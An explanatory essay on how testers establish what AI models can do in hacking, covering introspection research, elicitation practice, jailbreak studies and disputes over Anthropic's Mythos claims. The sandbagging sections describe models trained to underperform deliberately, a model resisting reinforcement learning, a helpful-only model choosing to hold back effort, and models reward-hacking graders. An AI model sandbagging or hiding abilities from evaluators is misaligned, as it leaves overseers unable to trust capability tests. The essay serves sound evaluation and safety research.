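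Broad ratings may also fail because a model's skill varies widely within a subject. When Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini predict different columns of the same dataset, it did very well on some and no better than chance on others. Only 19% of the variation in its scores was between datasets. Part of the variation arises because some columns are harder to predict, but a single rating for "medicine" would still hide most of the differences. A single rating for "hacking" could have the same problem, since finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills.

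### Can a model inspect itself?

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, discuss two apparent examples of introspection. In the first, a model describes the process behind its own creative writing, which they argue isn't introspection. In the second, a model correctly infers its temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, and they accept this as a minimal case of introspection.

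A more demanding test is to change a model's internal state and see whether its report changes. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, did this with "concept injection". To represent the concept of capital letters, for example, he recorded a Claude model's activations for a prompt in capitals and subtracted its activations for a control prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They sometimes reported an injection before writing anything related to the concept, so in those cases they couldn't have inferred it from their own words. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may make up the other details they report.

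The strongest evidence for introspection comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Researchers from Anthropic's fellows programme, MIT and elsewhere repeated the test on open models. With the standard prompt, Gemma 3 27B detected some injections and never reported one when there was none. Before post-training, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The researchers also traced the detection to particular parts of the network.

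The researchers then removed the direction in the model's activations that is associated with refusals. At one injection strength, the rate at which the model detected injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from 0% to 7.3%. This result supports the researchers' earlier suspicion that refusal training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states. A model may therefore wrongly answer "no" even when its activations contain the information needed to answer correctly.

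A simpler explanation is that an injected concept pushes the model towards "yes", whatever the question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) attributes models' apparent success in yes-or-no tests entirely to this push. However, the researchers who studied Gemma found that some injections and their exact opposites both led the model to report a detection. A single push towards "yes" can't explain this, because reversing the injection would reverse the push.

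*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the strongest case on the other side, pointing out that a model might notice that something is unusual without detecting a change to its activations. To test this, the researchers added trials in which they injected nothing into the activations but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injections. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to tell the two kinds of manipulation apart.

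Singh and colleagues' result shows that detecting an injection isn't enough to establish that a model monitors its own activations. They don't conclude that models can't introspect. They couldn't repeat Lindsey's test on the Claude models, and they think developers could probably train a model to distinguish the two manipulations.

Even a model that could detect every injected concept might be unable to predict accurately whether it could write an exploit. An injected concept is already in the activations when the researcher asks about it, but testing a capability means attempting a task, perhaps over hundreds of steps with tools. The activations at the time of the question may contain little information about how that attempt would end.

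Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, came closer to testing whether models know their own abilities. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using its activations as it read the question. They then tried the same prediction using another model's activations. If a model has private information about its own chances of answering correctly, its own activations should give better predictions.

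Across all questions, a model's own activations usually didn't predict whether it would answer correctly any better than another model's activations did. The models tended to succeed and fail on the same questions, so one model's chances of answering correctly were a good guide to another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Among these, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematics.

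This difference makes sense because a model's ability to recall a fact depends on what that model has memorised, while any model can infer a mathematics problem's difficulty from its text. Writing an exploit for a new flaw seems more like solving a mathematics problem than recalling a fact, but the study didn't test exploit writing. The three main models were also small, and the researchers measured information inside them that the models might not express if asked.

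Other comparisons also find that models have little private knowledge about themselves. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports no consistent advantage for models that predict their own correctness over models that predict another's. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the evidence mixed. But asking a different model whether a model can do a task may be about as informative as asking the model itself.

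### Overconfident forecasts and mistaken denials

Models usually overestimate their chances of success when researchers ask for a forecast, yet in conversation they sometimes deny abilities that they have. The same model can make both errors because the questions differ. In the forecasting studies, researchers described a specific, harmless task and asked for a percentage, so the models had no reason to decline. A request for an exploit is sensitive, and the reply "I can't" may come from a rule or a trained habit, as in the proposed pattern of "learned incapacity".

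A model may say "I can't write exploits" because its developer trained it to decline such requests, not because it estimates that it would fail. If asked to forecast its chance of writing the same exploit successfully, it might answer 80%. The denial would be wrong if the model could write the exploit, and the forecast would be too high if the model succeeded only 30% of the time.

The results with Gemma offer some support for this explanation, since weakening the model's refusals also made it deny injected concepts less often. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also found signs of detection inside a 32-billion-parameter model that its ordinary answers did not show, and better prompts brought them out. But both studies concern injected concepts, so they show that a model can deny something its activations register, not that it does so when asked about its hacking skill.

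In conversation, too, models sometimes overstate their abilities. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (2026) describes models that claim protective abilities they don't have, in invented conversations about violence. Users therefore can't assume that an assistant will only err by denying abilities it has.

In a direct test, researchers would record the model's reply when a user requests each exploit in a set, separately ask the model to estimate its chance of success, and then have a version that doesn't refuse attempt the same exploits. Barkan and colleagues suggest extending their forecasting experiments to dangerous tasks, but none of the studies here compares all three results.

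### What self-reports are useful for

A statement about the current session is often useful because the user can check it. If an assistant says it has no internet access, the user can look at the settings or ask it to open a page. Users can also easily compare statements about the model's name or training with the developer's documentation.

A model's forecasts of its own success can help a user decide which tasks to give it first, provided that the user has tested how well the forecasts distinguish tasks it completes from tasks it fails. The user can also correct the forecasts using past results. Kaddour and colleagues did this for forecasts that GPT-5.2-Codex made after attempting tasks. Across groups of similar forecasts, the average gap between the forecasts and the actual success rate fell from 42 percentage points to about 1. But the correction didn't make the model better at distinguishing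 its successes from its failures, which it did poorly. Most of the corrected forecasts would have to be close to 35%, its overall success rate, and would be of little use for judging any particular task.

Asking a model to look for faults in its work can be more useful than asking whether the work is correct. In one case from Kaddour and colleagues, a model gave a one-line repair to a library website an 85% chance of being right. When they told the model to look for bugs, it found that another part of the program would still leave out the information the repair was meant to add, and lowered its estimate to 25%. The repair failed, and a programmer could have checked that objection by reading the code, without trusting either percentage.

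A general statement such as "I'm not able to hack" is much less useful than a specific one because it doesn't specify a task, tools or a number of attempts. Someone with a zero-day would have to decide what to test before they could check it.

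## How testers find out what a model can do

A tester can have a model try to write an exploit, under conditions that give it a fair chance, instead of asking whether it could. Arranging those conditions is called elicitation, and it can change the result a great deal. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which better elicitation improved models' performance about as much as training them with five to twenty times more computing power would have. Two teams testing the same model could therefore disagree about whether it can hack.

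### The steps, and the error each one corrects

To find out whether a model can exploit flaws it has never seen in widely used software, a tester starts by choosing tasks whose outcome a person or a program can check. For example, the exploit might have to read a file that the attacker has no permission to open. A convincing description of an exploit then earns no credit, as in ExploitBench.

The tasks should also be new to the model, because a model can repeat a solution it saw in training. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models, asks evaluators to collect specific evidence of memorisation, such as long word-for-word passages from a known solution, before throwing out a high score.

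METR also has testers divide the tasks into a development set, on which they try out improvements, and a test set, which they use for the final score. If they tuned their prompts and tools on the test tasks, they might end up with ones that suit only those tasks. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set is a sign that the prompts and tools are too specific to the development tasks.

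Next, the tester deals with refusals so that they aren't scored as inability. A company can switch off its classifiers and use a helpful-only model, while an outsider may have to choose harmless tasks that need the same skill. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists separating safety refusals from limits on ability as one way to make comparisons between models more accurate.

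Removing refusals sometimes shows that a model struggles with the task itself. Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a harmful influence campaign on its own. The fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version, with its refusals removed, fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would need, which is much better evidence of inability than the refusal.

The tester then supplies tools, because without them a model may fail at tasks it has the skill to do. To write exploits, a model needs at least a command line where it can run its programs and see the results. It also needs a scaffold, software that feeds the model its instructions and results and helps it keep track of work too long to read at once.

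A test can also underestimate a model by ending too soon. If an exploit takes 60 steps and the test stops after 20, the model will fail even if it could have finished. Models also stop too early themselves. METR gives the example of a model that submits its answer without checking it, despite having plenty of budget left. A scaffold can fix this by showing the model how much budget remains and prompting it to check its answer.

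Better prompts correct a different error, in which the model has the skill but misunderstands the task or approaches it badly. The tester might explain how the tools work, ask for a plan, or try several wordings. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 had to complete a harmful side task alongside its main task without a second model noticing. It almost never succeeded with the standard prompt. An automated search then found a prompt that raised the success rate to 9.2%, and Anthropic concluded that the original result had underestimated the model. The test had only 24 tasks, so the exact figure is uncertain.

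The last step is to train the model on examples of good work, which can correct a habit of poor attempts when prompting has not. Testers are justified in doing this if the people they are worried about could also train the model, or if they suspect the model is holding back. But the examples may teach the skill instead of bringing it out. Training also does not always work better than prompting. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on successful examples from a similar test, the model's success rate rose less than it had with the better prompt, and it declined the side task more often.

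### Which failures count

After all this, the model will still fail some tasks, and the tester has to decide what those failures mean. METR's guidelines sort them by how easily someone could fix them:

| Kind of failure | Examples | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses on ethical grounds; it says it can't use the internet when it can; a bug cuts off its instructions | Fixes the problem and runs the task again, or counts the run as a success |
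| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Treats it as spurious, or looks for a fix on the development set and counts the failures that remain |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea, or lacks expertise | Tries to fix it on the development set and counts the failures that remain |

METR counts both ethical refusals and a mistaken "I can't" as spurious failures, because a little training would probably remove either one. It also includes "laziness", where a model does part of the task and suggests that somebody else finish it. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure. These failures also tend to recur in the same form. For example, a model might always assume that a task is easier than it is.

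METR wants a model's score to represent what someone could get from the model with a moderate amount of further work, even if the tester hasn't done that work. This is the reason for counting a refused run as a success, even though the model might have failed if it had tried. METR accepts the risk of error in both directions. Its *Autonomy Evals Guide* warns that the method overestimates a model if testers wrongly dismiss real failures as spurious, and underestimates it if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a distinct failure.

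METR described these guidelines as informed guesses when it published them. It had not yet run a full evaluation with them or confirmed that the three groups behave as it expected. Models have changed a great deal since 2024, but the main distinction is still useful. A tester who reports that a model failed 30 of 40 tasks should be able to say how many of the 30 were refusals, how many were bugs, and how many were errors in the work itself.

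### Repeated attempts

A small chance of success in one try can become a large one over many. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If a model produces a working exploit in 5% of tries, the chance of getting at least one in 50 tries is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92.3%.

| Success rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 50 tries | 500 tries |
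|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 39% |

These figures are right only if the tries are independent. Suppose there are 100 flaws, and one model has a 5% chance of exploiting each of them on every try. Another model always exploits five of the flaws and never exploits the other 95. Both average 5% in single tries. After 50 tries at every flaw, the first model will have exploited about 92 of them and the second only five. A tester who reports only the average can't tell these two models apart, so results for each task are more useful.

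Real models seem to fall somewhere in between. In the study by Suvarna and colleagues, Qwen3.5-9B had a 42% success rate. If that rate had applied equally to every task, the model would almost certainly have solved them all within 32 attempts. It solved only 85%, so some tasks must have been far harder for it than others.

Published scores often leave out this benefit of repeated attempts. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) studied 21 models on 16 benchmarks and argue that the usual practice of reporting one model's accuracy in one run systematically understates what people can achieve. They calculate the best result available at each cost if someone generates several answers, from one or more models, and always picks the right one. For many tasks, no one can choose that well. A patient given ten different diagnoses may not know which is correct, but an attacker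 can usually tell which exploit works because exploits are easy to test.

### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do the task well, where a reasonable prompt is one that doesn't supply the ability itself. To test whether a model can translate French words into English, a tester may ask it to imitate a professional translator but may not paste in a French-English dictionary.

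Testers can show that a model has a capability by finding one reasonable prompt that works, but they can't show that it lacks one, because nobody can try every prompt, tool, time limit and scaffold. A model's best score so far is therefore a lower bound on its ability, provided that the successes are genuine. Further work can raise that bound, but a lower score from a worse setup doesn't reduce it.

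Even with the setup fixed, a model that fails every attempt in a test may still be able to succeed occasionally. Suppose a model makes 50 independent attempts to exploit a flaw and fails every time. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all 50 about 61% of the time, so the tester can't rule out that rate. The highest success rate that would produce 50 failures in a row at least 5% of the time is about 5.8%. To rule out a 1% rate by the same standard, the tester would need about 300 failed attempts, and to rule out 0.1%, about 3,000. An attacker who makes more attempts than the tester may therefore succeed where the test found nothing.

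To show that a model cannot do a task, testers need evidence that no realistic setup would do much better. They can check whether the model succeeds on easier versions of the task. According to METR, a low success rate on easy tasks may indicate poor elicitation. A real limit is much more plausible if, for example, the model reliably exploits simple software flaws, has more trouble as they get harder, and fails on the hardest ones because of errors in its reasoning. It also helps to show that several rounds of better prompts, better tools and training have stopped raising the score.

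Testers can sometimes make their work easier by testing one step that the task requires, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a bottleneck assessment. For example, a model can't exploit a software flaw if it can't make the faulty code run. Testers can try many more prompts and tools on that step than on the whole exploit. They still have to consider whether the model might find a way around the step or a person could do it for the model.

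METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't expect another team to do significantly better. Ideally, another team then tries to do so. Evaluators also have to allow a margin for what more elicitation or time might add. METR also suggests checking that the whole procedure gives a reasonable score on a reference model. If it badly underestimates a model whose skills are already known, its results for a new model aren't very reliable.

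Companies have not always published enough for others to judge their claims about what a model can do. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares companies' reports on their chemistry and biology tests, including those for Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, with a published set of reporting standards. None of the reports gave full details of how the company had elicited the model's performance, so readers can't tell whether a low score means the model lacked the ability or the testers made too little effort to draw it out. None of the reports specified what result would prove its conclusions about capability wrong.

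### Tests on abilities that researchers hid

When testers fail to elicit an ability, they usually don't know whether the model has it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They could measure the hidden ability by using the password, and they then tried to recover it without the password.

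Training on a handful of good examples was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, a single correct example often did so. One example can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on one type of problem also improved performance on others, and could unlock abilities that Greenblatt and colleagues had hidden behind different passwords.

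When many of the examples were wrong, the model stayed below its hidden level no matter how many it received. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and the trainer rewards the good ones. This often worked but was less dependable, because a trainer can't reward good answers that the model never produces. The researchers warned that training might fail where a model's hidden ability exceeded what people could demonstrate.

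Those models were small and had no reason to hide their abilities. Researchers who repeat this kind of experiment today are mostly concerned with sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer could train a model to sandbag to mislead inspectors. A model might also sandbag without anyone intending it, for instance to avoid the restrictions that a high score would bring.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models, two of which it had trained to underperform. A second team had 160 person-hours to find those two by reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models, and the only model it was confident in approving was a sandbagger.

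The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct example exposed the sandbagger the team had missed. The other sandbagger underperformed only on a set of hacking puzzles, and the team ran out of time before it could train on those. Taylor and colleagues later trained the model on one example from that set, which raised its score by about 35 percentage points. Training on examples from other subjects had not helped, so for this model the example had to come from the kind of task on which it underperformed. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests recovered none of the hidden performance and lowered their scores on most tasks.

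A large gain from training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. One of the honest models gained 10 points on difficult science questions. On noughts and crosses, most models reached nearly 100% after seeing one winning game, because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves. Even on the hacking puzzles, the password raised the sandbagger's score by only 13 points, while training raised it by about 35, so the gain from training exaggerated how much the model had been hiding. Training on an example from the task worked well for getting full performance out of these models, but less well for identifying which of them had been holding back.

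In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the hidden performance was always at a level that a stronger model could demonstrate. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* covers the case where the supervisor was weaker than the model. The researchers trained models to sandbag on mathematics, graduate-level science and competitive programming, then tried to undo it. Training on examples followed by reinforcement learning reliably recovered the ability. Neither method worked reliably alone, according to the summary published by MATS, an AI safety research programme. With reinforcement learning alone, the model almost always got high marks by exploiting faults in the marking. Training on examples alone didn't restore full performance when the supervisor was much weaker than the model.

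Even the combined method worked only if the models couldn't tell training from normal use. If they could, they might perform well during training and sandbag again afterwards. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* reports that the tasks were also short, single-step problems. A model writing an exploit over hundreds of steps would have far more chances to make a mistake on purpose, and a tester would find it harder to tell that the mistake was deliberate.

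Reinforcement learning can also fail to bring out a model's abilities when the model resists it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that kept their abilities hidden during such training. Training on ordinary worked examples quickly recovered them.

Across these studies, good examples of the task were the most dependable way to recover a hidden ability. Prompts and general training against refusals were much less dependable. But researchers had deliberately built all the models to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues caution that such models may be easier to unlock than one that sandbags without being built to. Both of their sandbagging models came from the same Llama model, and only one team searched for them.

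### The limits of helpful-only models

Using a helpful-only model avoids open refusals, but the model may still underperform in less obvious ways. Taylor and colleagues mention that training against refusals could itself cause hidden underperformance if it removes only the explicit refusals. The model would then accept a dangerous task but do it less well than it could.

Anthropic checked its tests of Mythos 5 for refusals, deliberate errors and low effort, and for any sign that the model had considered them. It used a helpful-only version for some of the biology tests because the ordinary model was prone to refuse them. An earlier model, Mythos Preview, graded records of 1,700 biology runs by the helpful-only version and 740 runs by Mythos 5 itself on hacking and AI research. A researcher then read every record that scored above a low threshold.

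Eight of the nine such records came from the helpful-only version. In six of those, the model considered refusing a task, then decided to make a real effort. In the other two, it wrote in its reasoning that it would not try very hard at the most sensitive part of the task because of the potential harm. The ninth was harmless, since the model had only declined to use a trick that would have inflated its score.

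A helpful-only model isn't supposed to reason like this. Anthropic acknowledges that the behaviour adds some uncertainty to its biology results, but gives several reasons to think it had little effect. The model's doubts didn't seem to lead to refusals or noticeably worse work. It also tended to point out the weaknesses of its own answers, so an expert working with it would probably have noticed any hesitation and worked around it. Some of the tests that mattered most to Anthropic's conclusions also used tasks that weren't especially harmful, so the model had no reason to hold back on them.

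The last reason is the strongest because it doesn't depend on the model being open about what it is doing. The other two are weaker. In the two runs where the model said it would limit its effort, Anthropic couldn't tell whether the answers were any less useful than usual, since models make similar compromises just to finish the task. The grader was also looking mainly for things the model had written, and might have missed it holding back without saying so, just as people reading answers missed a sandbagger in the study by Taylor and colleagues.

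Nine records out of 2,440 is still a very small number, and Anthropic found no concerning sandbagging by Mythos 5 itself. None of the sampled tests was critical to the company's decisions about safeguards. For now, the public evidence on sandbagging comes mostly from models that researchers trained to sandbag, plus a few cases like these where a model considered holding back.

Anthropic also ran about 1,450 simulated investigations of the helpful-only version's behaviour. The model often said it would be wrong for an AI system to help with misuse, and then helped anyway. Anthropic makes these versions by training the harmless behaviour away, and here the training seems to have changed what the model did more than what it said. When a helpful-only model fails a task, the failure could be partly a side effect of that training rather than a limit of the released model.

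### Whose use is the test about?

A sceptic could object that all this effort produces a misleading number. The person with the zero-day is using a consumer app with its classifiers switched on, and can't remove the model's refusals, train it on examples or run it 500 times with a debugger attached. If a model writes the exploit only after specialists have spent a month on it, the result greatly overstates what an ordinary user could get.

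Testers also have to consider people other than ordinary users. METR gives several reasons for measuring more than what the model does as it stands. Someone could steal the weights, the developer could publish them, or its own staff could modify the model. Even if none of this happens, a widely available model has many users trying many approaches, and one of them may find a prompt that the testers missed. To find out what a criminal group with programmers could do, a tester should therefore allow scripts, repeated attempts and good tools, and should also allow training if the concern is a government that might steal the weights.

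The AI Security Institute similarly varies its elicitation to reflect the skills, knowledge and computing power of different attackers. Carter Musheno argues in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an article from the Washington research institute CSIS, that whether a capability is dangerous always depends on who is using the model. A model may add little for an expert who already has the knowledge or a novice who lacks the equipment, but a great deal for someone who is missing only what the model can supply.

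Researchers can measure that directly by giving some people access to a model, withholding it from others, and comparing how the two groups do. Musheno cites a study in which the odds of writing a workable plan for a difficult laboratory procedure were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with a leading model as for those with only the internet. If 20% of those with only the internet had succeeded, for example, about 54% of those with the model would have. But a trial of 153 people doing practical laboratory work found that access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether they completed several stages of it. A test of written plans would have been a poor guide to what those people could do in the laboratory.

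The gap between a plan and a result is probably smaller in hacking, where a model with the right tools can carry out the work itself. Testers can still measure how much depends on the user by running the same tasks twice, first with the strongest elicitation they can manage and then with the prompts, tools and safeguards of the public app. A company deciding how well to guard the weights would need the first result, while the person with the zero-day would want to know the second.

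## Whether an answer, or a developer's claim, proves ability

An answer shows that an assistant will attempt a task, but not that it can do it. Suppose the person with the zero-day tries another assistant, which replies with two pages of neatly commented code and an explanation of how the code takes control of the program. The code may still call a function that doesn't exist, or write a value a few bytes away from where it needs to be. An exploit that is nearly right usually does nothing or only crashes the program, so somebody has to run the code to find out whether it works.

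### Reading an exploit and running it

Researchers who study safeguards often have thousands of answers to score, and it is cheapest to use a program or another language model. Many early methods checked only that the model hadn't refused, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) showed could be misleading in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. When they tried to reproduce a published jailbreak that reportedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, the answers they got were mostly empty or incoherent. They also had people rate 1,361 answers from 1 to 5 and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. On that scale, a program that only searched for refusal phrases scored the answers an average of 0.48 higher than people did.

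Their own grader, StrongREJECT, has a language model decide whether an answer is a refusal, then rate from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. StrongREJECT's scores were only about 0.01 too high on average, so they predicted human readers' judgments far better than a search for refusal phrases did.

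A reader's opinion isn't enough to show that an exploit works. If the grader rates the two pages of code 5 for being specific and 4 for being convincing, the code scores (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875, even if the program stops with an error on its first line. Under the instructions reprinted in *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), the grader must also give the higher rating when unsure between two. Souly and colleagues chose questions that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a high score on them is little evidence of a rare skill.

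Some newer tests run the exploit instead. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, ExploitGym, which covers 898 known flaws. The model attacks a target holding a freshly generated secret, which it can read only if its code runs with privileges the target should not have granted. With two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview obtained the secret 226 times and Opus 4.6 did so 36 times.

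Even here, part of the score depends on judgment. The secret proves that the model broke in, but not that it used the intended flaw. A language model judged that Mythos Preview had done so in 157 of the 226 cases. A failure also may not show a lack of ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports the test creators' estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this kind of attack at all, so even a perfect hacker would fail on about a third of them.

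Running an exploit can also correct experts who have only read the code. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, an operating system. They might have judged it harmless from the source code, because FreeBSD has a standard defence against this type of flaw. But the defence didn't cover that function, so Mythos Preview's exploit worked.

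When a model reports flaws in software, some are much easier to confirm than others. If a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, a standard tool detects it automatically. Anthropic sent 112 such bugs, all found by Opus 4.6, to the makers of Firefox, and every one was real. But if a login page lets people in without a password, a tool detects nothing wrong, and a person has to work out what the page was meant to do before they can confirm the flaw.

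### How good are answers obtained despite safeguards?

An answer that someone gets past a model's safeguards may be worse than the model's normal work. Souly and colleagues reported this in 2024 and thought it explained why so many supposedly successful jailbreaks produced useless answers. The drop in quality is hard to measure with dangerous questions, because few people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and researchers often have no unrestricted version of the model for comparison.

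Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by making models refuse harmless questions. They instructed or trained models to decline school mathematics problems and multiple-choice biology questions, used eight known jailbreaks to get answers anyway, and marked the answers against the known solutions. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the model's normal accuracy that is lost:

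tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy

Accuracy after a jailbreak is measured only on the questions that the model answered, so remaining refusals don't count as mistakes. If a model normally gets 90% right and gets 60% right after a jailbreak, the jailbreak tax, which is the share of normal accuracy lost, is a third.

One jailbreak reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, while others that were about as good at getting an answer reduced it by almost nothing. The small losses show that the models had kept their skill in mathematics while refusing to use it, since no jailbreak could have restored a lost skill. This fits Harding and Sharadin's view that refusal training mostly leaves abilities intact, although the refusals here were artificial and the models, mainly from the Llama 3.1 family, are old.

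Newer models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice tests mostly about biology. They worded each question in ten ways and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%. With the jailbreak that was most effective at getting past Anthropic's classifiers, Opus 4.6 lost about 2%. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model's answers worse as protection.

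Hacking may be different. Across the five models, accuracy fell by 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on the one that needed the least. In a preliminary experiment, jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40% on a longer task that it had to carry out on its own. Writing an exploit over hundreds of steps is more like that task than like a multiple-choice test. However, 40% is an average over several jailbreaks, and an attacker would use the one that reduced performance the least.

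If someone gets past a model's refusal and the model writes a working exploit for a zero-day, it was clearly able to produce one, unless it copied a published exploit. If the exploit is broken, the model may be incapable of anything better, or the method used to get past the refusal may have made the answer worse.

### The case against believing the developer

Most people can't test the strongest hacking models and have only the developer's account of them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, and claimed that it had found thousands of severe flaws and could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software first.

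A sceptic would say that this arrangement makes the claim almost impossible to test. Members of the public get refusals from the models they can use, and these refusals reveal little about the company's best model. The company also benefits if people believe its model is dangerous. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* (2026) argues that alarming claims help Anthropic sell to governments and large companies, and compares them with OpenAI's marketing in 2019.

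The article's main complaint is that Anthropic's claim of "thousands" of severe flaws is based on 198 manual reviews. Carlini and colleagues write that outside security contractors checked 198 of the model's reports, gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them, and were within one level in 98%. If the same held for the remaining reports, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands more of high severity.

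If Anthropic had picked the 198 reports at random, the true rate of agreement would probably be between 84% and 93%, which is precise enough for the purpose. But the model filters out minor findings, and the company sends the most severe of those left to human reviewers first, so the 198 may not resemble the rest. Agreement about severity also doesn't prove that anyone could exploit the flaws.

Anthropic admits that some of its claims are "difficult to verify". At the time of the announcement, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, and Anthropic wouldn't describe the rest while attackers could still use them. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports and exploits. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it changes if the document does. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can check that the company already had it in April and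 hasn't altered it since. Until then, readers can't use the hash to judge whether the report is correct.

Tom's Hardware also argues that some of the flaws were less serious than they sounded, such as a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, which Anthropic itself thought would be hard to exploit. But Tom's Hardware goes too far in saying that Mythos Preview couldn't exploit any of the flaws it found in Linux. Carlini and colleagues report that the model failed to break into Linux from another computer, even after several thousand scans. But in nearly a dozen cases it combined several flaws into a working exploit, including one that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

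In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie say they think Anthropic is trying to act responsibly, but they call its announcement of Mythos Preview a "highlight reel". Nobody outside the company knows how often the model's unfiltered output reported flaws that didn't exist. Independent researchers had found that similar models detected nearly every real bug but also reported bugs in correct code. If Mythos Preview does the same, skilled people still have to check its output, and the published successes may not be typical.

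Language models do best on material that resembles their training data, which includes a lot of code from browsers, Linux and other popular open-source projects. Schneier and Lie therefore expect Mythos Preview to do worse on industrial control systems, medical device software, regional banking software and older embedded systems. They warn that an attacker who knows one of these fields could supply the knowledge the model lacks. They offer no test results for their prediction, and they call for independent audits to settle such questions.

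The sceptics' argument about motives is a good reason to want outside evidence, but it isn't evidence that the claims are false, because a company with a dangerous model would have the same commercial reasons to talk about it. Carlini and colleagues also report results that don't help a sales pitch, including the failed attempts on Linux and a flaw in virtual-machine software that Mythos Preview found but couldn't turn into a working exploit.

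### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) added results for a later version of the model. According to Epoch AI, the first tests had used an early internal version, and the later one was the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April:

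| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |

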